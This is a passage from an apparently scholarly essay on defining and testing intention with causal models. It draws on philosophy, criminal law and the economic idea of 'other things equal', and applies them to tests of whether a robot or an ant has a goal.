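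Ward and colleagues found two faults in this addition. It can imply that agents intend outcomes they know they cannot influence, and it can leave out the outcome that was their reason for acting. Both faults appear in an example about an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise watch-time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an addictive video keeps a user watching for one hour and a dull one for no time at all, while a user who falls asleep with the app open registers eight hours whatever is playing. The algorithm chooses the addictive video. Eight hours is the best possible result, so the definition implies that the algorithm intends it, even though its choice doesn't affect whether anyone falls asleep. The definition doesn't count the one hour of watching as intended, although that hour explains the choice.

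Their own definition fixes outcomes only in some circumstances. They call a complete specification of the background conditions a setting. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if there is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a collection *W* of settings for each variable in *Y*, with *e* among the settings for *O*, such that

E(*U*; π) ≤ E(*U*; π′, with *Y* as under π in the settings *W*)

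for some alternative policy π′ in the reference set. Here E(*U*; π) is the agent's expected utility under π. As before, everything must be minimal, and this now applies to the settings as well as the variables.

In settings where the user is asleep, watch-time is eight hours under every policy, so fixing it there changes nothing. Minimality removes those settings, so the algorithm intentionally causes only the one hour that users spend watching while awake. Similarly, in any setting where the doctor's operation fails, the patient would also have died without it, so minimality removes those settings and leaves only the cures.

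Ward and colleagues also give the example of a spy who signals to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield. He intentionally causes them to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west in the settings where the mines are in the west. If his signal doesn't arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, he did not intentionally cause that, even though he wanted it to happen.

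This leads to the theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own causal model. Suppose the outcome in setting *e* would have been the same under the alternative policy. Then fixing it in *e* makes no difference to the agent's expected utility, so we can remove *e* from the collection, which means the collection wasn't minimal. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes would have happened whatever it did.

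The theorem concerns the agent's own model, which may be wrong. In a well-known case, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the man's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death, even though he wanted it and caused it.

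Ward and colleagues also prove a result that often makes the calculation unnecessary. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows in the causal diagram runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. When Bob burns down his garage, such a path runs through the insurance money but not through Alice's car, which the fire also destroys, because nothing Bob cares about depends on the car.

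An outcome must be on a path to the agent's utility to be intended, but being on such a path is not sufficient. If Bob were fond of Alice and sorry about her car, the car would be on a path to his utility, but he would still not intend to destroy it. Knowing that the car would be destroyed anyway would remove one of his reasons *not* to start the fire.

Everything so far requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, which depends only on whether the agent's policy changes when someone fixes the outcome.

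### A payout without an explosion

Even complete knowledge of an agent's values may not be enough if the test involves a world that the agent thinks impossible. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, uses the example of a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the people on board but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, makes him the owner of the plane and analyses the case with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

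In Ashton's version, the payout is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have a negative value, which we can set at −50. Planting the bomb is then worth 50. The table gives the value of going shopping when various outcomes are certain anyway. The two columns differ in whether the owner's utility function counts a payout when there has been no explosion.

| What is certain anyway | Value of shopping if any payout counts | Value of shopping if a payout counts only after an explosion |
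| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The deaths | −49 | −49 |
| The explosion, which leads to the payout and the deaths | 51 | 51 |
| The payout | 101 | 1 |

In the middle column, the owner intends the explosion and the payout but not the deaths. The explosion counts as intended because fixing an outcome lets its usual consequences follow. If the plane were going to explode anyway, the owner would get the money without the bomb. This satisfies the requirement that Ashton calls means-end consistency in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), which is that anyone who directly intends a result also directly intends the steps necessary to reach it.

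The bottom row requires a number for a world that the owner's causal model rules out, in which the plane lands safely and the insurer pays. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the payout's utility in that world and, if so, whether the utility function contains hidden causal information.

In the right-hand column, the utility function gives 100 only to worlds where the plane has exploded, so a guaranteed payout by itself is worthless and only the explosion passes the test. The definition then implies that the owner intends to blow up his plane but not to collect the insurance. Yet the two utility functions agree about every world the owner thinks possible, so he would make the same choices with either, and nobody could tell which is correct by watching him.

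This is a smaller problem with human beings, who can tell us whether they would like the money without the explosion. It is more serious when we have inferred an agent's utility function from its choices, because those choices give no evidence of how the agent values the world in question.

Ashton also examines the definition that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed in 2015, which is closer to a blocking test. We prevent each outcome in turn and check whether the agent's best policy changes. To prevent the payout, we imagine an explosion after which the insurer refuses to pay, which is easy to do. But testing one outcome at a time has the same problem as the simple test of Louis. If the owner has two insurance policies and would be satisfied with either payout, he would plant the bomb even if one of them would not pay out, so by this test he seems to intend neither payout.

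None of these definitions makes the deaths intentional, so the owner could truthfully tell a court that he did not directly intend them. That would not be a defence, because the law also recognises indirect intent, which Ashton calls *oblique* intent. In England and Wales, a jury may find the intention needed for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this.

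Ashton turns the rule into a condition on probabilities. Let *R* be a result that the agent directly intends by doing *a*, *S* a side effect, and *C* a threshold close to 1. The agent obliquely intends *S* if either

P(*S* | do(*a*)) > *C* or P(*S* | do(*a*), *R*) > *C*.

The second inequality covers incompetent bombers. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the owner gets what he wants. He therefore obliquely intends their deaths.

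This condition doesn't depend on utilities or on what the owner would have done in other circumstances, so it avoids impossible worlds. But it counts many outcomes as intended, directly or obliquely. Ashton observes that the owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping, and that a surgeon who has to injure a patient in a life-saving operation intends the injury in one of these two ways. The law has to excuse the surgeon on other grounds.

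### Is an intention one of the causes?

In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) objects to starting from utility maximisation. On his view, we have to discover why people act before we can judge whether they acted rationally, so a definition of intention shouldn't assume that they did. He follows Anscombe, who stated both the blocking test and the guarantee test in 1957. If someone is doing *P* to bring about *Q*, she wrote, we contradict the intention by telling them that *Q* won't happen even if they do *P*, or that it will happen whether they do *P* or not.

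Compagno takes "If not *A*, then not *B*" to mean that *A* causes *B*, and "If the agent did not want *B*, they would not do *A*" to mean that *B* is an intended effect of *A*. He represents intention by marking one variable in a causal model as something the agent does and at least one of its effects as something the agent wants, and calls the result a final model. A fire produces heat and light, for example, and we might suppose that people light fires for the heat. If so, we would expect them not to light one when the room is already warm, and at any given temperature, how bright the room is should not affect whether they light one.

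He denies that the intention is a cause in the model. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and people smoke for the pleasure. He argues that a cause brings about all its effects, so calling the intention a cause would not explain why only the pleasure is intended. An intention would also have to depend on its own effects, and a cause cannot depend on what comes after it.

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024), a companion paper, uses the example of sport to show how we can misidentify an intended effect. Doing sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. It also wins them medals. If we guess that they do sport to be fit, their real aim might instead be a later effect (a long life), an earlier one (losing weight) or one on a separate causal branch (medals).

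Compagno would test whether people train to win medals by banning them from competitions, and whether they train to live longer by making them smoke. Weight loss is harder to test, because anyone we prevent from losing weight won't get fit either. He suggests a diet without protein, so that people lose weight but don't get fit. If they keep training on this diet, fitness was not their aim.

These experiments are meant as illustrations, but they show how hard it is to change only one effect. If we make a runner smoke and she gives up running, she might have cared only about fitness, because smoking also makes people less fit. Compagno's formula also has the flaw that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already repaired. It allows an action to have several intended effects, but interfering with them one at a time would miss both of Louis's. For example, he would have planted the bomb even if he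 had not wanted Sibella dead, so the test would not count her death as intended.

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, give the idea a mathematical form. They start with a house whose temperature depends on the weather and the heater. In their data, the house is always warm and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. The causal model has no arrow between the weather and the heater, so it cannot explain why they are correlated. If we add a variable for somebody's intention, which responds to the temperature and controls the heater, we get a loop from the heater to the temperature to the intention and back to the heater, which standard causal models don't allow.

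They get around this with a structural final model, which combines two copies of the original model with the same background conditions. The first copy describes what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and the second describes what did happen. The agent sets the heater in the second copy according to the temperature in the first, which they write as do⋆(*H*⋆ = *f*(*T*)). Bad weather would have made the house cold, so somebody turned the heater on. The weather affects the temperature in the first copy, which affects the heater in the second, so there is no loop.

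The function *f* replaces a utility function, and it doesn't have to be rational. Compagno and Zennaro do assume that the agent knows the true causal structure and that the background conditions stay fixed while the agent acts. Their basic version allows only one intended effect, and they leave multiple targets to future work.

An unexplained correlation between the weather and the heater is weak evidence of an agent. The causal model could be missing an arrow, and a thermostat would produce the same data. Compagno accepts that a final model alone can't establish that something is an action, and that researchers have to decide this independently.

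The argument that intentions cannot be causal variables is also weaker than it looks. A smoker lights a cigarette because she expects pleasure, and that expectation comes before the pleasure, so it can be an ordinary cause. Compagno and Zennaro agree that a model with separate times removes the loop, and object mainly that it needs more variables and repeated observations. They also say Ward and colleagues' approach breaks the rule against loops, but Ward and colleagues use only diagrams without loops and have no variable for intention. In their models, effects influence the decision only in the sense that the agent chooses its policy with those effects in mind. Whether to treat intentions as causes is therefore a modelling choice, and the tests for finding intentions are much the same either way.

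### Would the agent have failed?

The philosophers Anthony Kenny and Antony Duff, who both wrote about intention in criminal law, preferred to ask whether the agent would have failed if the effect had not come about. Bob would have failed if the insurer had refused to pay, but not if Alice's car had survived the fire.

If Louis wants both of his victims dead and the bomb kills only Sibella, he has partly failed, so by this test he intended Rufus's death too. The test doesn't require fixing outcomes in groups, because it doesn't depend on whether he would still have acted. It doesn't need a reference set either. Daniel would have been disappointed if programme 1 had produced no clinics, whatever his alternatives were.

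The drawback is that we can't recognise a failure without already having some idea of what the agent was trying to do. As Compagno points out, a boulder that rolls past a tree has missed it but hasn't failed to hit it. The failure test is useful for studying people, who can tell us what would have disappointed them, but it is of very little use for studying ants.

This test is also less clear about means than about ends. Suppose the plane owner's bomb doesn't go off, but the insurer pays him because of a clerical error. Whether he intended the explosion then depends on whether we count the failure of his plot or the success of his aim.

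### The terror bomber

The most persistent objection to all these tests comes from uncertainty about means. Philosophers often compare two pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other, the terror bomber, kills the same number of civilians so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. The usual view is that only the terror bomber intends the deaths, and many people think this makes his action worse.

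In his 1980 Tanner Lectures, Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber doesn't intend the deaths either. He only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they all came back to life after the surrender, he would have lost nothing, so by the failure test he did not aim at their deaths. But it seems absurd to say that someone who drops bombs on people to frighten their government does not intend to kill them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the deaths seem too close to what he does intend for us to treat them as a side effect.

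Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet the same problem in a version of the trolley case. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track that rejoins the main track before reaching them. Pulling the lever saves the five only because the trolley hits a man standing on the side track and stops.

If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, then the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If the model has a single variable for his death, and the trolley stops when he dies, then the person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the person pulling the lever cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

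Adding a variable to the model can also create an intention under the definition. In their example, a student values good grades at 10 and a job at 10, and studying costs her 1. Good grades lead to the job. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, so the grades are enough by themselves and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and attaching the value of the grades to it, changes this result even though the student is the same. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal group, so the definition implies that she intends both.

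The terror bomber's case depends on the arrows as well as the variables:

| Causal model | Would the bomber lose his reason to bomb if the deaths were certain anyway? |
| --- | --- |
| Bombing → deaths → surrender | Yes |
| Bombing → deaths → civilians seem dead → surrender | Yes |
| Bombing → injuries; injuries → deaths; injuries → civilians seem dead → surrender | No |

Bennett's conclusion requires the third model, where the injuries make the civilians seem dead and their actually being dead contributes nothing. Separating being dead from seeming dead isn't enough, since in the second model the civilians seem dead *because* they are dead. Their deaths are therefore a means to the surrender, just as the explosion was a means to the payout. The bomber would be happy to do without the deaths, but people are often happy to do without their means.

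In 1967 Philippa Foot raised the question of which model is correct, using a story about explorers in a cave. A large man is stuck in the entrance, and they can get out only by blowing him up with dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. But she recognised that anyone who relies on the closeness between blowing him to pieces and killing him must explain how close is close enough.

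William FitzPatrick argued in 2006 that a man's death consists in his being blown to pieces, and is not a separate event that this causes. For causal models, this amounts to a rule that two variables should represent things that can vary independently. It is a better rule than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which makes the right model depend on what the agent could imagine. Under their rule, a bomber who read Bennett would no longer intend to kill anyone on his next raid. FitzPatrick's depends on what bombs do to people, which is the same for every pilot. It is less decisive when the injuries take longer to kill, because being injured and being dead are then different events.

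In 1989, Warren Quinn allowed that the terror bomber may not strictly intend the deaths, and asked instead whether he intends to involve the civilians in something that will serve his purpose precisely through their involvement. He does, even in the third model, because he needs them to be injured. The pilot who bombs the factory needs nothing from the people who live beside it. Quinn's test therefore separates the two pilots without settling how injury is related to death, but it replaces the question of whether they intended to kill with the question of whether they intended to use people.

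A lawyer using Ashton's definition of oblique intent would not need to choose a model either, because the deaths are virtually certain in all three. But the deaths are virtually certain at the factory too, so both pilots would obliquely intend them.

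## What does "other things equal" mean in economics, and what can be borrowed from it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Ward and colleagues, test for intention by fixing outcomes in a causal model and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The Intentional Agency Experiment similarly requires the agent to consider a counterfactual in which only the link between action and goal changes, and to infer nothing further from that change.

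Gietelink Oldenziel admits that nobody can get a real agent to consider one. His defence is that economists also assume ceteris paribus, and that highly idealised models often turn out to be useful. The strength of this defence depends on what economists mean by "ceteris paribus". They have used the phrase in two senses and argued about it since the nineteenth century.

### Tendencies and disturbing causes

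According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), William Petty was probably the first to use the phrase *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") in an English publication, in 1662. He wrote that if new mines made silver twice as easy to get, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as it had been at five, *caeteris paribus*. The phrase sets aside anything else that might change the price of corn, such as a bad harvest.

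Mill (1844), in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, turned this precaution into a method. He wrote that economists study people as if they cared only about gaining wealth, avoiding work and enjoying expensive pleasures, though no economist had ever believed that people are really like this. Economists simplify in this way, he argued, because most effects have several causes, and to predict them we have to learn the law of each cause separately and then combine the laws.

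On this view, an economic law describes a tendency. The law of gravity, similarly, is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, so a balloon is not an exception to it. The air that holds up the balloon also slows every falling body, so the same two laws apply in every case. Mill compared disturbing causes of this kind to friction, which people at first allowed for by guesswork and later learned to calculate. Economists can also overlook a cause altogether. Mill advised them to check their predictions against what happens, because a discrepancy is often the only sign of the missing cause, and to take seriously what their opponents claim to have seen. He thought this made economists less likely to miss a cause, but that they still could.

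Mill thought economists had little choice of method, because they can hardly ever run a decisive experiment. To find out how trade restrictions affect national wealth, they would need two nations alike in everything except trade policy. Cairnes, in *The Character and Logical Method of Political Economy*, contrasted the economist with a chemist, who can put a substance under an air pump, in known, constant conditions, and then change its temperature. An economist has to study markets under whatever conditions exist. Cairnes concluded that economic doctrines describe what tends to happen, not what will happen.

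Alfred Marshall popularized the phrase "other things equal". He imagined locking up inconvenient causes in a pound called Caeteris Paribus, then letting them out one by one as the analysis went on. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics explains that he meant "pound" in the sense of "impound".

Changing which causes are held fixed can reverse the answer. In one of Marshall's examples, a cattle disease makes people eat more fish. To explain the price over the next year or two, he holds fixed the weather, because its effects soon cancel out, and the number of people brought up as fishermen, because it changes too slowly to matter. The extra demand then raises the price. Over a generation, more people learn to fish and the boatbuilders become better organised, so the same extra demand can lower the price, unless the sea is running out of fish.

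### Equal or absent?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes two kinds of ceteris paribus clause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A *comparative* clause requires other factors to keep whatever values they have. For example, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely, other things equal. An *exclusive* clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses only if no large force besides the sun's acts on them, and holding such a force constant isn't enough. The law that rising demand raises prices needs both clauses, since supply must stay the same and there must be no price controls.

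A comparative clause doesn't hold fixed the things that the changed factor influences. If alcohol slows people's reactions, we would miss part of its effect by comparing a drunk driver with a sober one who reacted equally slowly. In this respect the clause works like an intervention in a causal model. An experimenter can test a comparative law without knowing what the other factors are, because assigning subjects at random balances those factors, apart from chance differences. But the experiment may have side effects of its own. For example, a new teaching method might beat an old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers.

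The two clauses can lead to opposite verdicts about an ant. Suppose that an ant values sugar at 10, and has a 0.6 chance of reaching it by the left path and a 0.4 chance by the right. On sunny days, it also values the shade on the left path at 5. (The numbers are invented.)

| Weather | Left path, open | Left path, sugar blocked | Right path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunny | 6 + 5 = 11 | 5 | 4 |
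| Overcast | 6 | 0 | 4 |

An experimenter who works only on sunny days keeps the weather constant, so she satisfies the comparative clause. When she blocks the sugar on the left, the ant stays there, and she concludes that it doesn't want sugar, although sugar accounts for more than half of the path's value. On an overcast day, the disturbing factor is absent and the ant switches. Holding a rival motive constant without removing it can therefore hide the goal.

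Exclusive clauses are harder to state. Birds can fly, other things equal, but nobody could list everything that might stop a bird from flying. Without the clause, the law is false. If the clause means "unless something interferes", the law may be trivial, because it then amounts to the claim that birds can fly except when they can't.

One of the encyclopedia's examples of an exclusive law is that people who want something, and believe an action is the best way to get it, will attempt that action. The Intentional Agency Experiment relies on the same principle. If a robot takes the wrong corridor, someone who still believes it wants to charge can always suggest that something interfered.

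### A shopper and a price rise

Even when we know which sense of "other things equal" someone means, the clause is incomplete until they say what is held fixed. Suppose a shopper buys quantities *x* and *y* of two goods, and her utility is √(*xy*). Her income is 100 and each good costs 1. With this utility function she always spends half her income on each good, so she buys 50 of each and her utility is 50. The price of the first good then doubles to 2. How much of it does she buy, other things equal?

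| What stays the same | Income | Purchases of *x* | Purchases of *y* | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money income | 100 | 25 | 50 | 35.4 |
| Ability to buy the old bundle | 150 | 37.5 | 75 | 53.0 |
| Utility | 141.4 | 35.4 | 70.7 | 50 |

In the second row, she gets enough money to keep buying 50 of each, which costs 2 × 50 + 50 = 150. She spends it differently and ends up better off. In the third row, she gets just enough to be as well off as before. With an income of *m* she buys *m*/4 of *x* and *m*/2 of *y*, so her utility is *m*/√8, which is 50 when *m* is about 141.4.

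All three answers are correct. The first combines two effects of the price rise: *x* is more expensive relative to *y*, and the shopper is poorer. The other two try to remove the second effect by compensating her. If the price rises by only 1%, she buys about 49.75 under either of them. With money income fixed she buys about 49.50, a fall twice as large. Studying a smaller change therefore makes the choice between the two methods of compensation almost irrelevant, but we still have to decide whether to compensate her at all.

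Friedman (1949), in *The Marshallian Demand Curve*, argued that economists had chosen the wrong row. Marshall never gave a complete list of what a demand curve holds fixed. Later economists listed tastes, money income and the price of every other good, which gives the first row. Friedman listed tastes, *real* income and the prices of closely related goods. Real income means how well off the shopper's money makes her, as in the third row.

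We cannot hold everything else fixed, as Friedman shows by trying to fix total spending, all other prices and all other purchases. Our shopper would then still spend 50 on *y*, leaving 50 for *x*, so she would buy 25. This happens to match the first row, but it now follows from arithmetic, whatever her tastes are. When we fix this much, we learn nothing from her purchases about what she wants.

His main argument for fixing real income concerns a subsidy paid for by an income tax. For example, suppose that everyone is like our shopper and has 100 hours of labour, which can produce 100 goods in any mixture. The subsidy makes *x* 10% cheaper than *y*.

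| Method of prediction | Purchases of *x* | Purchases of *y* | Hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix money income and the price of *y* | 55.6 | 50.0 | 105.6 |
| Fix utility | 52.7 | 47.4 | 100.1 |
| Work out what 100 hours can produce | 52.6 | 47.4 | 100.0 |

The first prediction is impossible, because a subsidy doesn't create extra hours of labour. Holding utility fixed gives almost the right answer, though the error grows with the subsidy. But if a better machine makes *x* cheaper, people can have more of everything, and Friedman would use a demand curve for a higher real income. What to hold fixed therefore depends on why the price changed.

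Friedman was less successful as an interpreter of Marshall. He had to explain away a passage that Marshall added to the third edition of his *Principles of Economics*, and textbooks still call the demand curve that holds money income fixed "Marshallian". De Vroey (2004) finds Friedman's argument inadequate but credits him with drawing attention to the difference between Marshall and Léon Walras. In Friedman's account, Marshall built theories to solve particular problems, whereas economists in Walras's tradition prefer a general description in which every price can affect every other.

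Two of Friedman's distinctions are useful for tests of intention. One is between factors that influence the thing under study without responding much to it, such as income and tastes, and factors that also respond to it, such as the price of coffee when tea becomes more expensive. An economist holds factors of the second kind fixed only provisionally, and later works out how they react. An ant's hunger is like income. Its expectations about the other paths are more like the price of coffee, because finding one path blocked may change them.

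Friedman also notes that the points on a demand curve are alternatives, not a sequence of events, so "the same" does not mean "the same over time". Someone who watches an ant and then blocks its path, however, compares two successive events, so she has to assume that the ant hasn't become tired or full in the meantime.

### Which relations survive a change?

In his 1944 monograph *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, the economist Trygve Haavelmo gave a general account of what can safely stay fixed. By experimenting with a car on a flat, dry road, he explained, we could find out exactly how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. Knowing this relation would be enough to drive the car, but the relation would no longer hold if some part of the engine changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still would. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent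 that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

When ants chose their own path, 84% of those that went left reached the sugar. That figure depends on their habit of going left in dry weather, so it isn't autonomous, and it fell to 60% when an experimenter chose the path. The chances of reaching the sugar by each path in each kind of weather stayed the same, so they are more autonomous. Any intervention in a causal model replaces one equation and keeps the others, so it assumes that the others are autonomous.

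Robert Lucas applied the idea to people's decision rules in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters were using past data to estimate how households respond to changes in income, then using those estimates to predict the effects of new government measures. Lucas objected that households choose their responses based on how they expect their income to change, so a new measure can change those responses. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

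Suppose a household wants to spend the same amount every year and can earn 5% interest. If it receives a single payment of $100, it can spend about $5 more a year forever. If its annual income rises permanently by $100, it can spend the full $100 more each year. A forecaster who has seen only single payments would estimate that households spend about 5% of any extra income. For a permanent tax cut, this estimate would be too low by a factor of about 20, even though the household's preferences haven't changed. Many economists responded by trying to base their forecasts on tastes and technology, which they expected to be more autonomous than decision rules.

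Lucas described this kind of revision as a problem for forecasters, but Kenton and colleagues use it to identify agents. A tester therefore can't hold the robot's policy fixed, since a change of policy is the evidence the tester wants. The tester has to hold fixed the robot's goal and its beliefs about everything except the blocked action. These may not be autonomous either, because a robot that learns that *a*₁ no longer leads to a full battery may start to doubt whether the charging point works at all.

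### Do isolated results carry over?

Philosophers of economics have defended idealised models on grounds beyond their usefulness. Uskali Mäki sees false assumptions as a way to isolate one cause. He often discusses a model by the nineteenth-century economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen, who imagined a city in the middle of a uniform plain with no navigable rivers. Because the fields differ only in their distance from the city, the model shows how distance alone affects what farmers grow. Mäki argues that the model can be true about the influence of distance even though no such plain exists.

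In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992), Daniel Hausman asks when economists are entitled to rely on a vague ceteris paribus clause. He requires, among other things, that the law be reliable in the area where they use it, that adding specific qualifications make it more reliable, and that they can usually explain its failures by naming what interfered. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, because it replaces the empty excuse that "something interfered" with a claim that other people can check, such as that the government capped the price.

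Nancy Cartwright objects to how scientists use laws after the isolation. In work from 1983, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she complains that laws with ceteris paribus clauses may be true but cover only the few cases where conditions are right. Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material to another, holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction. Most materials aren't like that, yet scientists also use such laws to explain less ideal cases.

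To do this they have to assume that a cause makes the same contribution alongside other causes as it does alone. Mill made that assumption, and it is correct for forces in classical mechanics. Schurz proved that a comparative law holds in all circumstances only if the causes do not interact, in a sense he defines. In moderately complex systems, causes usually do interact. Cartwright later added that economic models start from few general principles and need many special assumptions to produce any result, so the result may depend on those assumptions as much as on the cause the economist meant to isolate.

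Her objection applies to the ant on the overcast day. Its switch to the right-hand path shows that it wants sugar when the sky is overcast. If its wants simply add up, it also wants sugar in the sun, and its attraction to the shade hides this. But perhaps heat stops an ant from wanting sugar at all. Such an ant would also switch paths on overcast days and stay on the left on sunny ones.

We can distinguish these two ants by shading both paths on a sunny day. The right-hand path is then worth 4 + 5 = 9 to an ant that still wants sugar, and the blocked left-hand path is worth 5, so the ant switches. An ant that has stopped wanting sugar has no reason to switch. Cartwright is right that the overcast test doesn't establish what the ant wants in the sun, but this is a reason to run another test rather than give up on isolation. Balancing a rival motive across the actions can also be better than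 removing it, because the ant stays in the conditions we want to know about.

### Making the fixed factors explicit

Logicians have made the list of fixed factors part of the notation. In *Everything Else Being Equal*, a paper from 2009, Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy attach a set of statements, Γ, to each comparison between possible worlds. Two worlds *w* and *v* are equal with respect to Γ if

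for every statement φ in Γ, φ is true in *w* exactly when φ is true in *v*.

An agent who prefers one thing to another "other things equal" is then comparing only worlds that are equal in this sense. If Γ is empty, we can compare any two worlds. If Γ contains every statement, no different world is left to compare with the actual one, much as Friedman's shopper had no choice left once everything else was fixed.

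Suppose two corridors lead to the charging point, and a caretaker always locks one of them. The robot goes left, the right corridor is locked, and the robot charges. Each row of the table compares this case with a different world.

| What Γ fixes | Alternative world | Does the robot charge? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which corridor the caretaker locks | The robot goes right, and the right is locked | No |
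| Whether the robot's corridor is open | The robot goes right, and the left is locked | Yes |
| Which corridor the robot takes | The robot goes left, and the left is locked | No |

The first row shows that going left was the best reply to what the caretaker did. Game theorists make this comparison when they define a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. In the second row, the robot would have charged whichever way it went. The third row shows that going left did not guarantee a full battery.

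Davide Grossi, Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber found the same structure in several logics of agency in games, in their 2015 paper *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms*. In one, an agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every world where the agent makes the same choice, whatever the others do. This fixes the agent's own action, as in the third row. Another describes what a group can achieve by changing only the variables it controls, which fixes everyone else's variables, as in the first row. Both are reasonable accounts of what an agent can bring about, but they hold opposite things equal.

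Other logicians start from normality rather than equality. Smith's *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy* extends the possible-worlds treatment of counterfactuals to conditionals with a ceteris paribus clause. This approach is closer to the exclusive sense, since a normal world is one without unusual disturbances.

This notation doesn't specify what to put in Γ. If the caretaker chose which corridor to lock before the robot arrived, the first row describes what would have happened if the robot had gone right. If he watches the robot and locks whichever corridor it doesn't take, the second row does. To choose between the rows, we must know how the caretaker behaves and decide which counterfactual worlds are relevant.

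### What the appeal to economics justifies

Economics supports Gietelink Oldenziel on one point, which is that a definition isn't ruled out just because it uses a counterfactual nobody can produce cleanly. Mill defended economics in the same way, by comparing it to geometry, which is useful even though nobody can draw a perfect line.

The analogy is weaker as a defence of the procedure. An economist who holds a shopper's utility fixed does the calculation, so the shopper doesn't need to imagine anything. In the Intentional Agency Experiment, the robot has to keep its other beliefs fixed while it chooses. Its score therefore depends both on whether it wants to charge and on how well it can reason about a false supposition.

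Economists and testers also reason in opposite directions. Mill assumed that people want wealth and worked out what they would do. He thought this assumption was reasonable because people can learn about human desires largely by examining their own, and it made up for the economist's lack of experiments. A tester sees what the robot does and tries to work out what it wants, so the tester can't start by assuming what it wants.

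The analogy also leaves open what to hold fixed. The robot believes that the corridor is clear, the charging point has power and the plug fits, and together these beliefs imply that *a*₁ will probably work. It can't keep them all and also believe that *a*₁ will fail. Like the shopper's extra income, Gietelink Oldenziel's omnipotent being, who steps in at the last moment, is an outside adjustment that allows the rest to stay as it was. A tester who locked a door instead would be fixing a different set of beliefs. One who removed the corridor would be changing the menu of options, which, as Amartya Sen pointed out, can itself affect what people choose.

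The "other things equal" clause conflicts with the experiment's rule that one wrong choice shows a robot does not have the goal. Mill warned against this kind of inference, because a cause that produces only a tendency will sometimes fail to produce the result. A robot that wants to charge tends to take the best corridor for charging, so a wrong choice is conclusive only if nothing else was influencing the robot.

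To justify the verdict, the tester would have to write the clause out in full: the robot's goal and its estimates for *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄ stay the same, it believes what the tester tells it about *a*₁, it has enough time to compare the corridors, and it has no other reason to prefer one of them. The tester can check the time with a clock. But checking whether the robot has another reason to prefer a corridor means finding out what it wants, which would take another test of intention.

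## Which facts should stay fixed when an action is imagined to fail?

When a tester asks a robot to suppose that its best action will fail, the robot has to decide what else would be different. Gietelink Oldenziel imagines an omnipotent being who steps in at the last possible moment to make the action fail, which is meant to keep everything else the same. He needed this being because even people usually assume other things about the world when they suppose that an action will fail.

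What else we assume when we imagine an action failing can change the verdict. Suppose a robot has to get a parcel across a river by bridge L, bridge R or a long detour. With probability 0.1 there is a flood, which closes both bridges. If there is no flood, L succeeds with probability 0.95 and R with probability 0.9, independently. The detour succeeds with probability 0.6 whether or not there is a flood. Overall, L has a 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 chance of success and R has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance, so the robot picks L. The tester then tells it that L will fail.

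If the robot changes only its estimate for L, it picks R, since 0.81 is more than 0.6. But it might treat the failure as evidence. L fails in every flood and one time in 20 without a flood, so

P(flood | L fails) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69.

R then has only about a 0.31 × 0.9 = 0.28 probability of working, and the robot takes the detour. A tester who expects it to choose R would conclude that the robot doesn't want to deliver the parcel, although that is all it wants. With these success rates, a robot that reasons from evidence takes the detour whenever it initially gives a flood a probability above about 2.4%, so this can happen even when floods are rare.

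We can see where the two ways of reasoning diverge by listing what the robot thought possible before the tester spoke:

| State of the river | Probability | Would L work? | Chance that R works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood | 0.100 | No | 0 |
| No flood, trouble on L | 0.045 | No | 0.9 |
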